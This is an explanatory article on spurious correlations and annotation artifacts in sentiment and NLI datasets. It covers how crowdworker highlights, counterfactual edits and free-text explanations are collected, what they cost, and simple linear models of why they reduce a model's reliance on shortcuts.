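# Using crowdsourced human feedback to reduce reliance on spurious correlations in language models

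## What are spurious correlations in text, and what can people supply besides labels?

In machine learning, a spurious correlation, or shortcut, is a pattern that predicts the label in a model's training data but is not what makes the label correct. A model that relies on a shortcut scores well on test data from the same source but fails when the pattern changes. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of neural networks that seemed to recognise pneumonia in chest X-rays but were relying on metal tokens in scans from different hospitals.

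Text models also learn shortcuts, often from the habits of the people who write or label their training data. Researchers have tried to remove these shortcuts by paying crowdworkers, who do small tasks online, to supply more than labels. The workers might mark words, rewrite the text, or write a sentence of explanation. Researchers then train the model on this feedback along with the labels, hoping it will stop using the shortcut.

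### Two tasks, and a shortcut in each

Sentiment classification asks whether a text, often a film review, is positive or negative. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, trained linear classifiers on reviews from the film site IMDb. A linear classifier gives each word a weight and adds up the weights, so anyone can see how each word affects the prediction. "Horror", "script" and "minutes" pushed the prediction towards negative, and "romantic" pushed it towards positive. The word "horror" appears more often in bad reviews, but it isn't a criticism in itself, since plenty of people love horror films.

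The same team took its training reviews and cut every passage that an editor had to change to reverse the sentiment. The remaining text fit either label. A linear classifier trained on this text still got 57.8% of ordinary test reviews right, and a small recurrent network got 60.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. BERT, a language model pretrained on a large body of general text, got 49.2%. So the remaining text does carry a modest signal about the label, but a pretrained model may make less use of it.

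In natural language inference (NLI), a model is given a premise and a hypothesis and must decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or is neutral towards it. Because the answer depends on both sentences, a classifier given only the hypothesis should do no better than always choosing the most common label. On SNLI, a dataset of about 570,000 sentence pairs, always choosing the most common label scores 34.28%, but the hypothesis-only classifier in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) scored 69.00%.

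### How the label gets into the wording

The way SNLI was made helps explain its spurious correlations. Crowdworkers read an image caption and wrote three sentences: one definitely true (entailment), one that might be true (neutral) and one definitely false (contradiction). Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, suggest that workers adopted simple strategies to write these quickly. To contradict a caption, they negated it or said the people in it were asleep. To write a neutral sentence, they added a purpose, or an adjective such as "tall" that the caption could not confirm. To write an entailed one, they replaced "dog" with "animal" or just deleted words. As a result, 8.8% of entailed sentences contain only words from their caption, against 0.2% of the others. Even "cat" became a sign of contradiction, probably because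 so many of the pictures showed dogs. The instructions may have encouraged these habits, since their sample answers included animals outdoors and puppies running "to catch a stick".

Gururangan and colleagues call these patterns annotation artifacts, meaning spurious correlations that come from the habits of the people who wrote or labelled the data. Artifacts can arise even when every pair is labelled correctly. "Nobody is outside" does contradict a caption about people in a field. The problem is how words are distributed across the labels. Poliak and colleagues list "Nobody" as occurring in 52 SNLI hypotheses, all of them contradictions.

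Poliak and colleagues tested hypothesis-only models on ten NLI datasets, and on six the models did better than always guessing the most common label. The largest relative gains came on datasets where people had written the hypotheses, which fits the recipe explanation. In another of the six, which researchers had converted from a different task, the model could instead use knowledge about the world. The hypotheses include sentences like "Experts were sentient", and a model can guess that experts are sentient and campaigns are not. It would be odd to train a model to ignore that knowledge. A high hypothesis-only score is therefore a warning, but someone still has to check which words produce it.

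### Why labels alone cannot choose

Suppose each training review has a label *y*, equal to +1 or −1, a genuine feature *c* (what the reviewer thought) and a shortcut *s* (the genre). A linear classifier computes the score *w_c·c + w_s·s* and predicts its sign. If *c* and *s* both equal *y* in every training example, the score is *(w_c + w_s)·y*. The training loss then depends only on the sum of the two weights, so a classifier that puts all its weight on genre fits the data as well as one that puts it all on opinion. Adding more examples in which *c* and *s* both equal *y* does not change this. If the shortcut is reversed at test time, so that *s* = −*y*, the score becomes *(w_c − w_s)·y*, and the classifier gets every example wrong if *w_s* is larger than *w_c*. Ye and colleagues add that neural networks tend to favour the simpler of two equally predictive patterns, and a single word is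 simpler than a relation between two sentences.

Real data include some examples that contradict a shortcut, but their labels may provide very little evidence against it. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) tested the rule that a premise entails any hypothesis built from its own words. They used MultiNLI, a successor to SNLI with text from several genres, and counted 2,158 training examples that support the rule and 261 that contradict it. Of those 261, 133 have a negation in the premise and none in the hypothesis, so a model can fit them by learning a second shortcut about negation while keeping the first.

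*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training* (Gui and Ji, 2025) cites a theoretical result that a learner cannot tell spurious factors from causal ones without auxiliary information. Feedback from people is one possible source of that information.

### Highlights, edits and explanations

The table shows feedback on an invented review labeled negative and on an NLI pair labeled contradiction from the data of Kaushik and colleagues. The edited hypothesis is also from their data, and the rest of the feedback is made up for illustration.

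| | Film review | NLI pair |
|---|---|---|
| Original | This horror film has a dull script, and I was bored within minutes. (negative) | Premise: An older man with glasses raises his eyebrows in surprise. Hypothesis: The man has no glasses. (contradiction) |
| Highlight | "dull", "bored" | "with glasses" in the premise, "no glasses" in the hypothesis |
| Counterfactual edit | This horror film has a gripping script, and I was hooked within minutes. (positive) | New hypothesis: The man wears glasses. (entailment) Or new premise: An older man without glasses raises his eyebrows in surprise. (entailment) |
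| Free-text explanation | The reviewer found the writing dull and lost interest early. | If the man is wearing glasses, he cannot be without them. |

A highlight, which many papers call a rationale or feature feedback, is a span of the input that an annotator marks as evidence for the label. In the review, it separates "dull" from "horror", which the label failed to do. Highlights work less well on the NLI pair, where "no" is real evidence for contradiction, because the premise mentions glasses, but is also the artifact. A highlight marks the word without showing the relation to the premise that makes it evidence. Unmarked words are also ambiguous, since an annotator may skip a word because it is irrelevant or because two marks seemed enough.

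A counterfactual edit is a minimal human rewrite that makes a different label correct. The original is the seed example, the rewrite is a contrast example, and a training set that combines the two is counterfactually augmented data (CAD). Because most of the text stays the same, "horror", "script" and "minutes" now appear once with each label, so they don't predict the label within this pair. For NLI, it matters which sentence the editor changes. The new hypothesis in the table removes "no" along with the contradiction, so "no" still predicts contradiction. The new premise keeps the hypothesis "The man has no glasses" but changes its label, so a model that reads only hypotheses sees the same text with two different labels. Either edit shows one change that is enough to flip the label, but it doesn't identify everything else in the text that is relevant to the label.

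A free-text explanation is a sentence or two in which the annotator says why the label is correct. It can state the missing relation and bring in knowledge that appears nowhere in the input. *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) collected explanations for SNLI. One worker justified a contradiction between holding a stick and being empty-handed by noting that holding a stick means using one's hands. Such explanations are hard to produce from artifacts. On the first 100 test pairs, a model that saw only the hypothesis got 66 labels right, while a similar model produced about 7 correct explanations. However, a model that learns to write explanations may still use artifacts to choose its labels. Explanations also have distinctive wording of their own, and a classifier that read only the explanation recovered the SNLI label 96.83% of the time.

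### How to tell whether a model uses a shortcut

An in-domain test, which uses data from the same source as the training set, cannot show whether a model relies on a shortcut, because the shortcut works there too. Researchers use several other tests, and their results conflict often enough that it matters which test a paper reports.

The most common is an out-of-domain test, which uses data from a different source. Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT on film reviews and tested it on Amazon reviews of products such as cosmetics, appliances and software. Accuracy was 80.0% after training on original film reviews alone and 85.1% when edited reviews made up half of a training set of the same size. The gain is useful for classifying product reviews, but it is weak evidence that BERT stopped relying on genre, because reviews of appliances seldom mention horror films. The gain could also come from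 the many new words of praise and complaint that the editors added to the training data. An out-of-domain test can also miss a shortcut that works in both datasets. For example, negation is associated with contradiction in both SNLI and MultiNLI, so a model trained on one can use that shortcut on the other and look robust.

A challenge set tests whether a model relies on a specific shortcut by including examples where that shortcut gives the wrong answer. McCoy and colleagues made the best-known one for NLI, HANS, from templates that produce pairs such as the premise "The doctor was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The doctor paid the actor". Every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise, but the premise does not entail it. BERT and three older models, all trained on MultiNLI, almost always answered "entailment". They were nearly perfect on the half of HANS where that is the right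 answer and mostly below 10% on the other half, where chance is 50%. BERT scored 0% on the non-entailed pairs in which the subject and object had swapped places.

A result like that is hard to explain without the shortcut. Improvements on HANS need more careful interpretation, since a model that merely predicts "entailment" less often will gain on one half of the set and lose on the other. One of the older models showed part of this pattern, doing better than the other models on some of the trick cases and worse on some of the straightforward ones. A challenge set also covers only the shortcuts its designers thought of.

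For test sets built from counterfactual edits, *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) proposes a strict score called contrast consistency, which gives a model credit only if it labels every example in a group of near-identical ones correctly. Such edits expose a hypothesis-only model because its prediction can't change when only the premise does. Suppose it labels a share *a* of the original pairs correctly, and editors keep each hypothesis but rewrite its premise twice, once for each of the other two labels. The model is then wrong on both rewrites of each pair it originally labeled correctly, and right on exactly one rewrite of each pair it got wrong. Its accuracy on the rewrites must therefore be (1 − *a*)/2, which is 15.5% for *a* = 0.69. Kaushik and colleagues measured 15.4%. BERT, which saw both sentences and trained on all of SNLI, fell from 90.4% on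 original pairs to 54.3% on those with rewritten premises.

Edited tests have a weakness because editors have habits too. BERT could tell original from edited film reviews with 77.3% accuracy, so a model trained on edits has an advantage on edited tests that may not come from relying less on shortcuts.

An edit can also remove the suspected cue without changing the correct label. Because a correlation in the data does not prove that a model uses it, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, had a language model make such edits and checked whether the classifier's prediction changed. BERT depended on nine of ten cues they had found in MultiNLI, and RoBERTa, a close relative, depended on six. On sentiment data, they found no cue that the models depended on. This result and BERT's failure to learn from the leftover review text suggest that the "horror" shortcut, though clear in linear classifiers,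 is a smaller problem for pretrained models than the NLI artifacts are.

"Hard" subsets are selected from an existing test set, so they require no new text and no change of domain can affect the result. Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI test set into examples that a hypothesis-only classifier gets right and those it gets wrong. The best of their three full NLI models scored 93.4% on the easy part and 72.7% on the hard part. *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Ross, Peters and Marasović, 2022) instead finds words that correlate with a label in the training data and keeps the test examples where those words suggest the wrong label. But hard examples may be hard for other reasons, and they can contain artifacts of their own. Gururangan and colleagues point out that once the contradictions containing "no" are removed, "no" becomes a sign of the other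 two labels. The subsets can also be small; the one Ross and colleagues used for NLI had 333 examples.

Researchers get the most control by planting a cue themselves. They tie an artificial pattern to an answer in the training data, then remove or reverse it at test time. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) gave each subject area its own sentence pattern, fine-tuned the open language model OLMo-2 on the result, and then swapped the patterns. Accuracy fell from 0.92 to 0.51 for the 7-billion-parameter version and from 0.94 to 0.40 for the 13-billion version. Because the researchers planted the cue, they know what caused the drop. But such experiments can't show how often natural data contain patterns this clear-cut, or whether a remedy that works on a planted cue would work on subtler patterns.

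### Shortcuts in the language models of 2025 and 2026

Larger models still rely on spurious correlations, though the evidence is better for some claims than for others. Shaib and colleagues also tested finished models, and on a tweet sentiment task GPT-4o fell from 0.69 to 0.36 when the prompt used a less favourable template. They call this result speculative because they cannot confirm what GPT-4o trained on. Their method also sorts templates by whether the model originally answered correctly with them, which accounts for part of the drop, and GPT-4o is now an old model. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) concludes that language models frequently skip multi-step reasoning and rely on surface patterns instead. Ravuru and Srivastava found spurious correlations in RewardBench2, a set of preference data for reward models, which score a chatbot's answers. *When Confidence Rises Too Early*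 (2026) tests models that reason step by step by giving them a hint, and counts the reasoning as a shortcut if the answer is right with the hint and wrong without it. The clearest recent experiment is *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), which studied an agent that could search the web or run code. During reinforcement learning, the agent's factual questions carried a meaningless tag. When the same tag appeared on school-level maths problems, needless searches rose by 39.2 points. Tagging the maths problems in training instead had almost no such effect on the use of code. The agent had improved steadily on the factual questions and hardly at all on the maths, so it may have picked up the cue only where it was learning.

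## How is the feedback collected, and what does it cost?

For all three forms of feedback, an annotator first reads a text. The forms differ in how much work the annotator does next and how easily a researcher can check the result.

### Highlights

Highlighting evidence should add little time to labeling, because anyone who reads a review closely enough to label it has already noticed some of the evidence. *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization* (Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko, 2007) measured the extra time on IMDb film reviews. One author highlighted 1,800 reviews, averaging 8.55 highlights in each. Two authors and two paid students took part in the timing study, and neither task used crowdworkers.

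The guidelines told annotators to mark the most important words and phrases that would tell someone to see the film, or not to see it. One example of a negative highlight ended "Yawn. Yawn. Yawn." Annotators had to mark enough to make a convincing case, but they could skim the plot summary. The guidelines said that annotators who reread a paragraph to look for more were probably working too hard.

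Each of the four annotators labelled 50 reviews, highlighted another 50 that came with labels, and did both on a final 50. Labelling alone took between half a minute and 1.7 minutes per review, while doing both took roughly 1 to 4 minutes. Doing both took 1.6, 1.9 and 2.4 times as long as labelling alone for three of the annotators, and 4.5 times as long for one of the students. That ratio is high partly because this student was the fastest labeller of the four. The student also marked twice as many highlights as the other student.

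Having the label in advance saved the two students no time. One took as long to highlight a labelled review as to label and highlight an unlabelled one, and the other took slightly longer with the labelled reviews. Most of the time seems to go into reading the review and finding the passages. This result comes from only two people and 150 reviews, but if it holds more widely, adding highlights to an old dataset is wasteful when the same money would buy new labels and highlights together.

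The annotators agreed fairly well about the most striking passages and less well about how many to mark. If any overlap counts as agreement, the more thorough student marked 69.6% of the other student's highlights, while the less thorough student marked only 42.3% of the more thorough one's. Depending on the annotator, between 75.5% and 91.4% of highlights overlapped with somebody else's. Annotators sometimes marked the same passage but disagreed about what it showed. Two of them marked part of a sentence about a film that comes together despite "its numerous flaws", one as evidence for a positive label and the other for a negative one.

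DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, assembled seven datasets with highlights and paid for new highlights on three of them. They wanted exhaustive highlights, which cover all the evidence in a document, so that they could tell when a model had missed some. They hired freelancers through Upwork and crowdworkers through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. They reported the hourly rate for film reviews, and the other two rates are calculated from the times and payments.

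| Text | Annotators | Minutes per document | Pay per document | Pay per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Two fluent English speakers (Upwork) | 5 | $0.71 | $8.50 |
| Wikipedia passages with a yes/no question | Three crowdworkers per passage (Mechanical Turk) | 21 | $1.50 | $4.29 |
| Articles on medical trials | Four medical professionals (Upwork) | 31 | $13 | about $25 |

The pay per document is for one annotator, so a Wikipedia passage cost $4.50 in total. The crowdworkers needed more than 10,000 approved tasks and an approval rate above 98%, yet they earned the least. DeYoung and colleagues describe the low rate as unintended and say the task took longer than they had expected. The freelancers instead qualified through a trial on a few documents. For the film reviews, the team compared the freelancers' trial highlights with its own.

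Ordinary highlights seem to leave out much of the evidence. In the film reviews that Zaidan and colleagues released, these highlights covered 7.45% of the text in the validation set. When annotators had to mark all the evidence, coverage rose to 19.1%. For the medical articles, it rose from 1.38% to 4.47%. The exhaustive sets are small (50 reviews, for instance), but the gap is large enough that ordinary highlights probably miss more than half of the evidence in a typical document. A training method that treats every unmarked word as irrelevant will therefore be wrong about many words.

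DeYoung and colleagues also report agreement using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.71 for film reviews, 0.62 for the Wikipedia passages and 0.74 for SNLI. These values somewhat overstate agreement, because the researchers compared each annotator with a majority vote that included that annotator's own marks.

Datasets disagree partly because researchers ask annotators different questions. *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations* (Tan, 2021) contrasts two sets of instructions. In the first, annotators were to mark the "most important" words that would tell someone to see a film. In the second, for a later sentiment dataset, they were to mark all words that reflect the sentiment. If a review is labeled negative, praise for the film's lighting belongs in neither set of words, but a lukewarm remark about the acting might belong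 only in the second. For some labels, annotators may have nothing to mark. If the task is to find personal attacks in online comments, a comment is harmless because it contains no attack, and no span of text is evidence of that.

### Free-text explanations

Camburu and colleagues collected e-SNLI on Mechanical Turk, with one written explanation for each training pair and three for each validation and test pair. Because a written explanation could contain anything, whereas anyone can check that a highlight falls on real words in the text, they put much of their effort into blocking bad answers before workers could submit them.

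Workers saw the premise, the hypothesis and the correct label. They first highlighted the words they considered essential to the label. For an entailment they had to mark at least one word in the premise, and for a contradiction at least one in each sentence. For a neutral pair they could mark words only in the hypothesis, which was meant to stop them from confusing the two sentences. They then wrote an explanation using the words they had marked. The software required at least half of those words to appear with the same spelling, along with some unmarked words, since an explanation has to link the key words. It also rejected anything shorter than three tokens and any copy of the premise or hypothesis.

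The instructions asked workers for reasons that would make sense on their own, such as "Anyone can knit, not just women" rather than "It cannot be inferred they are women." For entailment, workers had to justify every part of the hypothesis that didn't appear in the premise, but one good reason was enough for the other two labels.

These rules produced highlights and explanations in one pass, but they also shaped both. Workers could not highlight words in the premise of a neutral pair, even if they thought those words mattered. Workers also already knew the label, so they were justifying someone else's answer, and their explanations may differ from how they would have reached it themselves.

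Many workers still wrote very little. Some filled in templates, such as "Just because [whole premise] doesn't mean [whole hypothesis]". Camburu and colleagues listed these templates, searched the dataset for explanations within ten character edits of one, and had workers redo the 11% that matched. They also graded a random sample of 1,000 explanations by hand, giving partial credit to those that covered only some of the required reasons. The final error rate was 9.62% overall, with 19.55% for entailment, 7.26% for neutral pairs and 9.38% for contradictions.

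Entailment was hardest for two reasons. It required the most complete answer, while workers had an incentive to keep their answers short. The hypothesis was also often little more than a piece of the premise, which leaves almost nothing to explain. In one of Tan's examples, the premise was that men in green hats appeared to be attending a gay pride festival, and the hypothesis was that men are attending a festival. The worker's explanation was that the men are attending the festival. In another, the premise stated outright the hypothesis that some bikers were on a stone road, but the worker argued that the presence of spectators implied a bike competition.

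Tan thinks better filters would not solve the whole problem, because explaining is harder than labelling. Most people can predict that a car will start when they turn the key, but few can say why. People also leave out steps that seem obvious, and psychologists have found that people's reports of their own reasoning can be quite inaccurate. This argument is strong for moral judgements or hiring decisions but weaker for a simple NLI pair, where the missing step is usually short and a careful worker could supply it.

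The work was also spread unevenly. The 6,325 workers wrote an average of 86 explanations each, with a standard deviation of 403, so a few must have written a great many. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* lists the writing styles of small groups of annotators as one source of artifacts, and with free text, a prolific worker's style can show up in many explanations.

It is unclear how the cost of an explanation compares with that of a highlight. In *A survey on improving NLP models with human explanations*, Hartmann and Sonntag (2022) suspected that explanations take longer to write, but found no study that had timed both.

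### Counterfactual edits

The collection process is best documented for edits. Kaushik and colleagues recruited editors on Mechanical Turk, accepting only US residents who had completed at least 500 tasks with an approval rate above 97%. They ran pilots to set the pay and revise the instructions. 713 workers contributed, and the final data contain edits by 518 of them.

For sentiment, the researchers dropped the longest 20% of IMDb reviews to keep the job manageable and sampled 2,500 of the rest, half positive and half negative. Two workers edited each review, with instructions to make the opposite label apply, keep the text coherent, and avoid unnecessary changes. Over four weeks, the researchers read every edited review and rejected about 2% because the sentiment hadn't changed or the text was spam. Sixty reviews had no acceptable edit. For each of the other 2,440, the researchers picked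 one edit at random.

For NLI, the researchers sampled 2,500 pairs from SNLI. In one task, workers kept the premise and rewrote the hypothesis twice, once for each of the other two labels. In another, they kept the hypothesis and rewrote the premise twice. Three different workers then checked the label of each new pair, and the researchers settled any case where the three disagreed. A pair stayed in the dataset only if all four of its edits were valid, which removed about 9% of the data. This loss was larger than the 2% for reviews, but a single invalid edit also removed the other three edits to the same pair. If edits failed independently, a failure rate of 2.4% per edit would produce the same loss.

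These checks mostly concerned the label. Workers were told to avoid unnecessary changes, but breaking that instruction, for example by rewriting half a review to reverse its sentiment, was not a stated ground for rejection.

In the pilots, workers took about 5 minutes per review and 4 minutes per NLI sentence. Workers were paid $0.65 per revision and $0.15 per verification. The whole study cost $10,778.14, or $0.94 for each of the 11,504 edits in the final data. Reviews cost more than this average because the team bought two edits of each and kept one. The 5,000 revisions cost $3,250 at $0.65 each, or $1.33 per usable review. The remaining $7,528 comes to $0.83 per usable NLI edit, including verification. Neither figure includes the four weeks the researchers spent reading.

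The published rates don't quite add up to the total. At $0.65 per revision, 15,000 revisions would cost $9,750, leaving enough for about 6,900 verifications, but checking each of the 10,000 new pairs three times would take 30,000. If $0.65 instead covered a task with two NLI revisions, the total would be $11,000, which is close to the published figure. But at 4 minutes per sentence, workers would then have earned about $4.90 an hour, and Kaushik and colleagues state that everyone earned more than the federal minimum wage of $7.25. The cost per usable edit is therefore safer to rely on than the hourly pay.

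Two people edited each review, so the team could measure how much they agreed on what to change. The team marked the positions where each editor had replaced or inserted words, then divided the number of positions both editors changed by the number at least one changed. This ratio, the Jaccard similarity, averaged 25.5%. For example, two editors who each changed ten positions, four of them the same, would score 25%. Agreement was 41.6% on reviews of up to 50 tokens and fell to 16.2% on the longest reviews.

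Low overlap means that a passage one editor left alone may be one that another editor thought essential. It doesn't mean that the edits were bad, since a long review offers many ways to reverse its verdict. Some editors swapped adjectives, some changed "3 stars out of 10" to "8 stars out of 10", and some put scare quotes around the praise to make it sarcastic.

Editors can also reintroduce the artifacts they are supposed to remove. When they turned an entailed hypothesis into a contradiction, "no" was among the ten words they inserted most often. The same habit made negation a clue to the contradiction label in SNLI, and the editing instructions did not discourage it.

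### Would experts do better?

*Contrast Sets* recommends that researchers write the edits for test sets themselves, because it is hard to explain to crowdworkers what a dataset is meant to test. Experts took 1 to 3 minutes per example for most of its ten datasets. Comparing this with the crowdworkers' 4 or 5 minutes is misleading, because the texts and tasks differ. Changing a sentence about a pair of photographs took about 30 seconds, while changing a sentence's grammatical structure took 10 to 15 minutes.

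Film reviews allow a fairer comparison, since the experts edited 588 of the same reviews that Kaushik and colleagues had used. Three experts took about 70 hours in total, or 7 minutes per review including checking, so they were no faster than crowdworkers. Their edits may have been harder for a model. BERT, trained only on original reviews, classified 84.2% of the experts' edits correctly, against 88.3% of the crowdworkers' edits in what appears to be the same set-up. People did about as well on the experts' edits (93.9%) as on the originals (94.3%).

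At 7 minutes each, experts would need about 290 hours to produce the 2,440 edited reviews in the crowdsourced dataset, which is a lot of a researcher's time for a small training set. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (Huang, Liu and Bowman, 2020) suggests a compromise in which experts guide crowdworkers during collection so that the edits target particular shortcuts. For example, an expert who noticed "no" appearing in many of the contradictions could tell workers to write them another way.

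Such guidance would add to the cost of collecting edits, which is already a problem. Huang and colleagues assume, based on earlier work on collecting NLI data, that a crowdworker takes about as long to edit an example as to write a new one. If they are right, a researcher could collect a new labelled example in place of each edit, so an edit is only worthwhile if it improves a model more than the new example would.

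## Why should this feedback help when more labels may not?

Labels can't distinguish between two features that always occur together, but most shortcuts have exceptions. A learner that saw enough well-reviewed horror films might stop treating "horror" as a bad sign. Small mathematical models show why even these exceptions can fail to correct the learner, and what an edit adds that another labelled example would not.

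### A causal definition of a shortcut

These models rely on a causal definition. A feature is spurious if it is correlated with the label, but changing it while keeping the rest of the text fixed would not change the label. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, imagines restaurant reviews in which pizza tends to get praise and sushi complaints. If 75% of the pizza reviews are positive, the word "pizza" predicts a positive label, but changing "pizza" to "sushi" in "the pizza was amazing" leaves the sentence just as positive. Changing "amazing" to "greasy" reverses the sentiment.

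The correlation exists because something else, such as reviewers' tastes, affects both which dish they review and how they rate it. Both "pizza" and "amazing" predict the label, so counting words and labels can't distinguish words like "pizza" from words like "amazing". Eisenstein concludes that any useful definition of spuriousness requires knowledge of the task. A crowdworker who changes "amazing" and leaves "pizza" alone supplies that knowledge.

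### Why a regression gives weight to a shortcut

Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, put this into a linear model with four variables. For film reviews, *x₁* could be how favourable the language is, *x₂* the genre and *y* the sentiment, here a number whose sign gives the label. The hidden variable *z* affects both language and genre:

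- *z = u_z*
- *x₁ = b·z + u₁*
- *x₂ = c·z + u₂*
- *y = a·x₁ + u_y*

Each *u* is independent random noise with mean zero. Only *x₁* affects *y*, so *x₂* is correlated with *y* purely because both depend on *z*. An ordinary least-squares regression of *y* on the two features gives *x₂* the weight

[Var(*x₁*)·Cov(*x₂*, *y*) − Cov(*x₁*, *x₂*)·Cov(*x₁*, *y*)] / [Var(*x₁*)·Var(*x₂*) − Cov(*x₁*, *x₂*)²],

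and swapping *x₁* and *x₂* gives the formula for the other weight.

If every coefficient and every noise variance is 1, both features have variance 2, their covariance is 1, and their covariances with *y* are 2 for *x₁* and 1 for *x₂*. The regression weights are then (2·2 − 1·1)/(2·2 − 1) = 1 on *x₁* and (2·1 − 1·2)/3 = 0 on *x₂*. The shortcut *x₂* gets no weight because it adds no information about *y* once *x₁* is known.

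This changes if the learner sees *x₁* with measurement error. With an error variance of 1, the variance of the measured *x₁* rises from 2 to 3 and nothing else changes. The weights become (2·2 − 1·1)/(3·2 − 1) = 0.6 on *x₁* and (3·1 − 1·2)/5 = 0.2 on *x₂*. The shortcut is now useful because it provides information about *z*, and so about the true value of *x₁*. As the error variance grows without limit, the weight on *x₁* approaches 0 and the weight on *x₂* approaches 0.5.

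The regression would reach these weights even with unlimited data, so more examples from the same source would not remove the shortcut. An in-domain test would not expose it either, because using the shortcut lowers the mean squared error from 1.67 with the measured *x₁* alone to 1.60 with both features. If *c* changes from 1 to −1 in a new domain, the error with both features rises to 1.92, while the error with *x₁* alone stays at 1.67.

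The meaning of measurement error is less obvious for text, since a computer reads every word correctly. Kaushik and colleagues argue that a network trained on limited data represents meaning imperfectly, which has a similar effect. This is plausible, but it weakens the case against collecting more labels, because more data or better pretraining should improve the representation and so shrink the weight on the shortcut. With an error variance of 0.1, that weight is only 0.03. A smaller weight would fit the evidence that pretrained models depend less on words like "horror" than simple linear classifiers do.

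### What an editor changes

If somebody could set *x₁* without regard to *z*, *x₂* would no longer be correlated with *x₁* or *y*. Both terms in the numerator of *x₂*'s weight would then be zero, so the regression would give the shortcut no weight even if *x₁* were measured badly. With the same variances as before, *x₁* would get a weight of 2/3.

Kaushik and colleagues argue that editing resembles such an intervention. The editor produces a second version of each review, with a different *x₁* and the opposite label but the same *x₂*. Every value of *x₂* then appears once with *y* and once with −*y*, so the two are uncorrelated in the combined data. If the edit also turns *x₁* into −*x₁*, the weight on *x₂* is exactly zero. If it only turns *x₁* into −*x₁*/2, the weight is about −0.08, so the model relies slightly on *x₂* in the opposite direction. Edits may fall short in this way because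 editors are told to change as little as possible.

A highlight identifies *x₁* but doesn't change the correlations in the data, so the training method has to use the highlight. In this regression, dropping *x₂* would be enough, and would again give *x₁* a weight of 2/3. Kaushik and colleagues find it less clear how to do the equivalent in a deep network, whereas edits need only ordinary training. The model doesn't cover free-text explanations, which can give a reason without isolating a feature.

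Another reading of the data is that the label causes the text. A reviewer has an opinion before writing, and SNLI's crowdworkers knew which label they were writing for. Here *z* affects both the label *y* and another hidden trait, such as the film's genre. The label produces *x₁*, and the trait produces *x₂*. With every coefficient and noise variance equal to 1, the weights are 0.625 on *x₁* and 0.125 on *x₂* even without measurement error. This reading makes a better case against relying on more labels, because the words are only an imperfect sign of the writer's opinion and the shortcut therefore remains useful however well the model represents the words.

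The editor now writes the review that would have existed if the opinion had been the opposite and everything else the same. This again removes the correlation between *y* and *x₂* and brings the weight on *x₂* to zero.

It is often hard to say which reading is right, because an annotator who labels a finished text works in the other direction, from text to label. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) shows that methods that try to remove shortcuts without edited examples need a different training penalty for each direction and offer different guarantees in new domains. Edits work under both readings, provided that the editor changes everything that should change and nothing else.

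### Edits that miss some of the evidence

Editors rarely change every part of an example that affects its label. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) gives the example of a premise about a lady whose two children are eating a pizza. The hypothesis says that the two children are eating something, and an editor changes "eating" to "drinking" to create a contradiction. A model that learned only from this pair would rely only on the verb, so it would miss the contradiction if the hypothesis said "three children" instead.

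In their model, the label *y* is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each example has robust features, whose relation to the label stays the same in new data, and spurious features, whose relation to the label can change. Given the label, every feature follows a normal distribution with variance 1. The mean is *y·μ_r* for the robust features and *y·μ_s* for the spurious ones, where *μ_r* and *μ_s* are vectors of length 1.

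Suppose there are four robust features, each with a mean of *y*/2, and one shortcut with a mean of *y*. Least squares on the original examples gives each robust feature a weight of 1/6 and the shortcut 1/3. The ideal classifier gives each robust feature 1/4 and the shortcut 0. If editors move all four robust features to the mean of the opposite class, training on both the originals and the edits recovers the ideal classifier.

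Now suppose editors change only one of the four features, which accounts for a quarter of the squared length of *μ_r*. The other three appear unchanged with both labels, as the shortcut does, so they also get a weight of zero. The edited feature gets a weight of 0.4.

Joshi and He measure error as the mean squared difference from the ideal classifier's score, on test data where the shortcut is no longer informative. A model trained without edits has an error of 1/6, or about 0.17. If the edits cover a share *t* of the squared length, the error is 1/2 − *t*/(1 + *t*), which is 0.30 when *t* is 0.25. Incomplete edits are therefore worse than none when *t* is below 0.5. Joshi and He's Proposition 1 gives a threshold of about 0.767, but their appendix proof omits the correlation between the edited and unedited robust features, which arises because both depend on the label. Their main conclusion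 still holds, but over a narrower range of *t*.

The same assumptions also determine how often each classifier gets the label right, and this depends heavily on what happens to the shortcut.

| Training data | Joshi and He's error | Accuracy if the shortcut still works | Accuracy if it becomes uninformative | Accuracy if it reverses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 0.17 | 92% | 76% | 50% |
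| With edits to one robust feature | 0.30 | 69% | 69% | 69% |
| With edits to two | 0.17 | 76% | 76% | 76% |
| With edits to all four | 0 | 84% | 84% | 84% |

Incomplete edits lower accuracy when the shortcut no longer predicts the label, because the model loses more from missing genuine evidence than it gains from dropping the shortcut. They still raise accuracy when the shortcut predicts the wrong label, as it does in many challenge sets. The same edited data could therefore improve results on a challenge set and worsen them on an ordinary out-of-domain test. Even perfect edits lower accuracy where the shortcut still predicts the right label.

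Highlights have the same problem. If annotators mark only one of the four robust features, and the training method treats every unmarked feature as irrelevant, least squares produces exactly the same classifier as it does with the incomplete edits. Ordinary highlights leave out much of the evidence, so this is a realistic concern.

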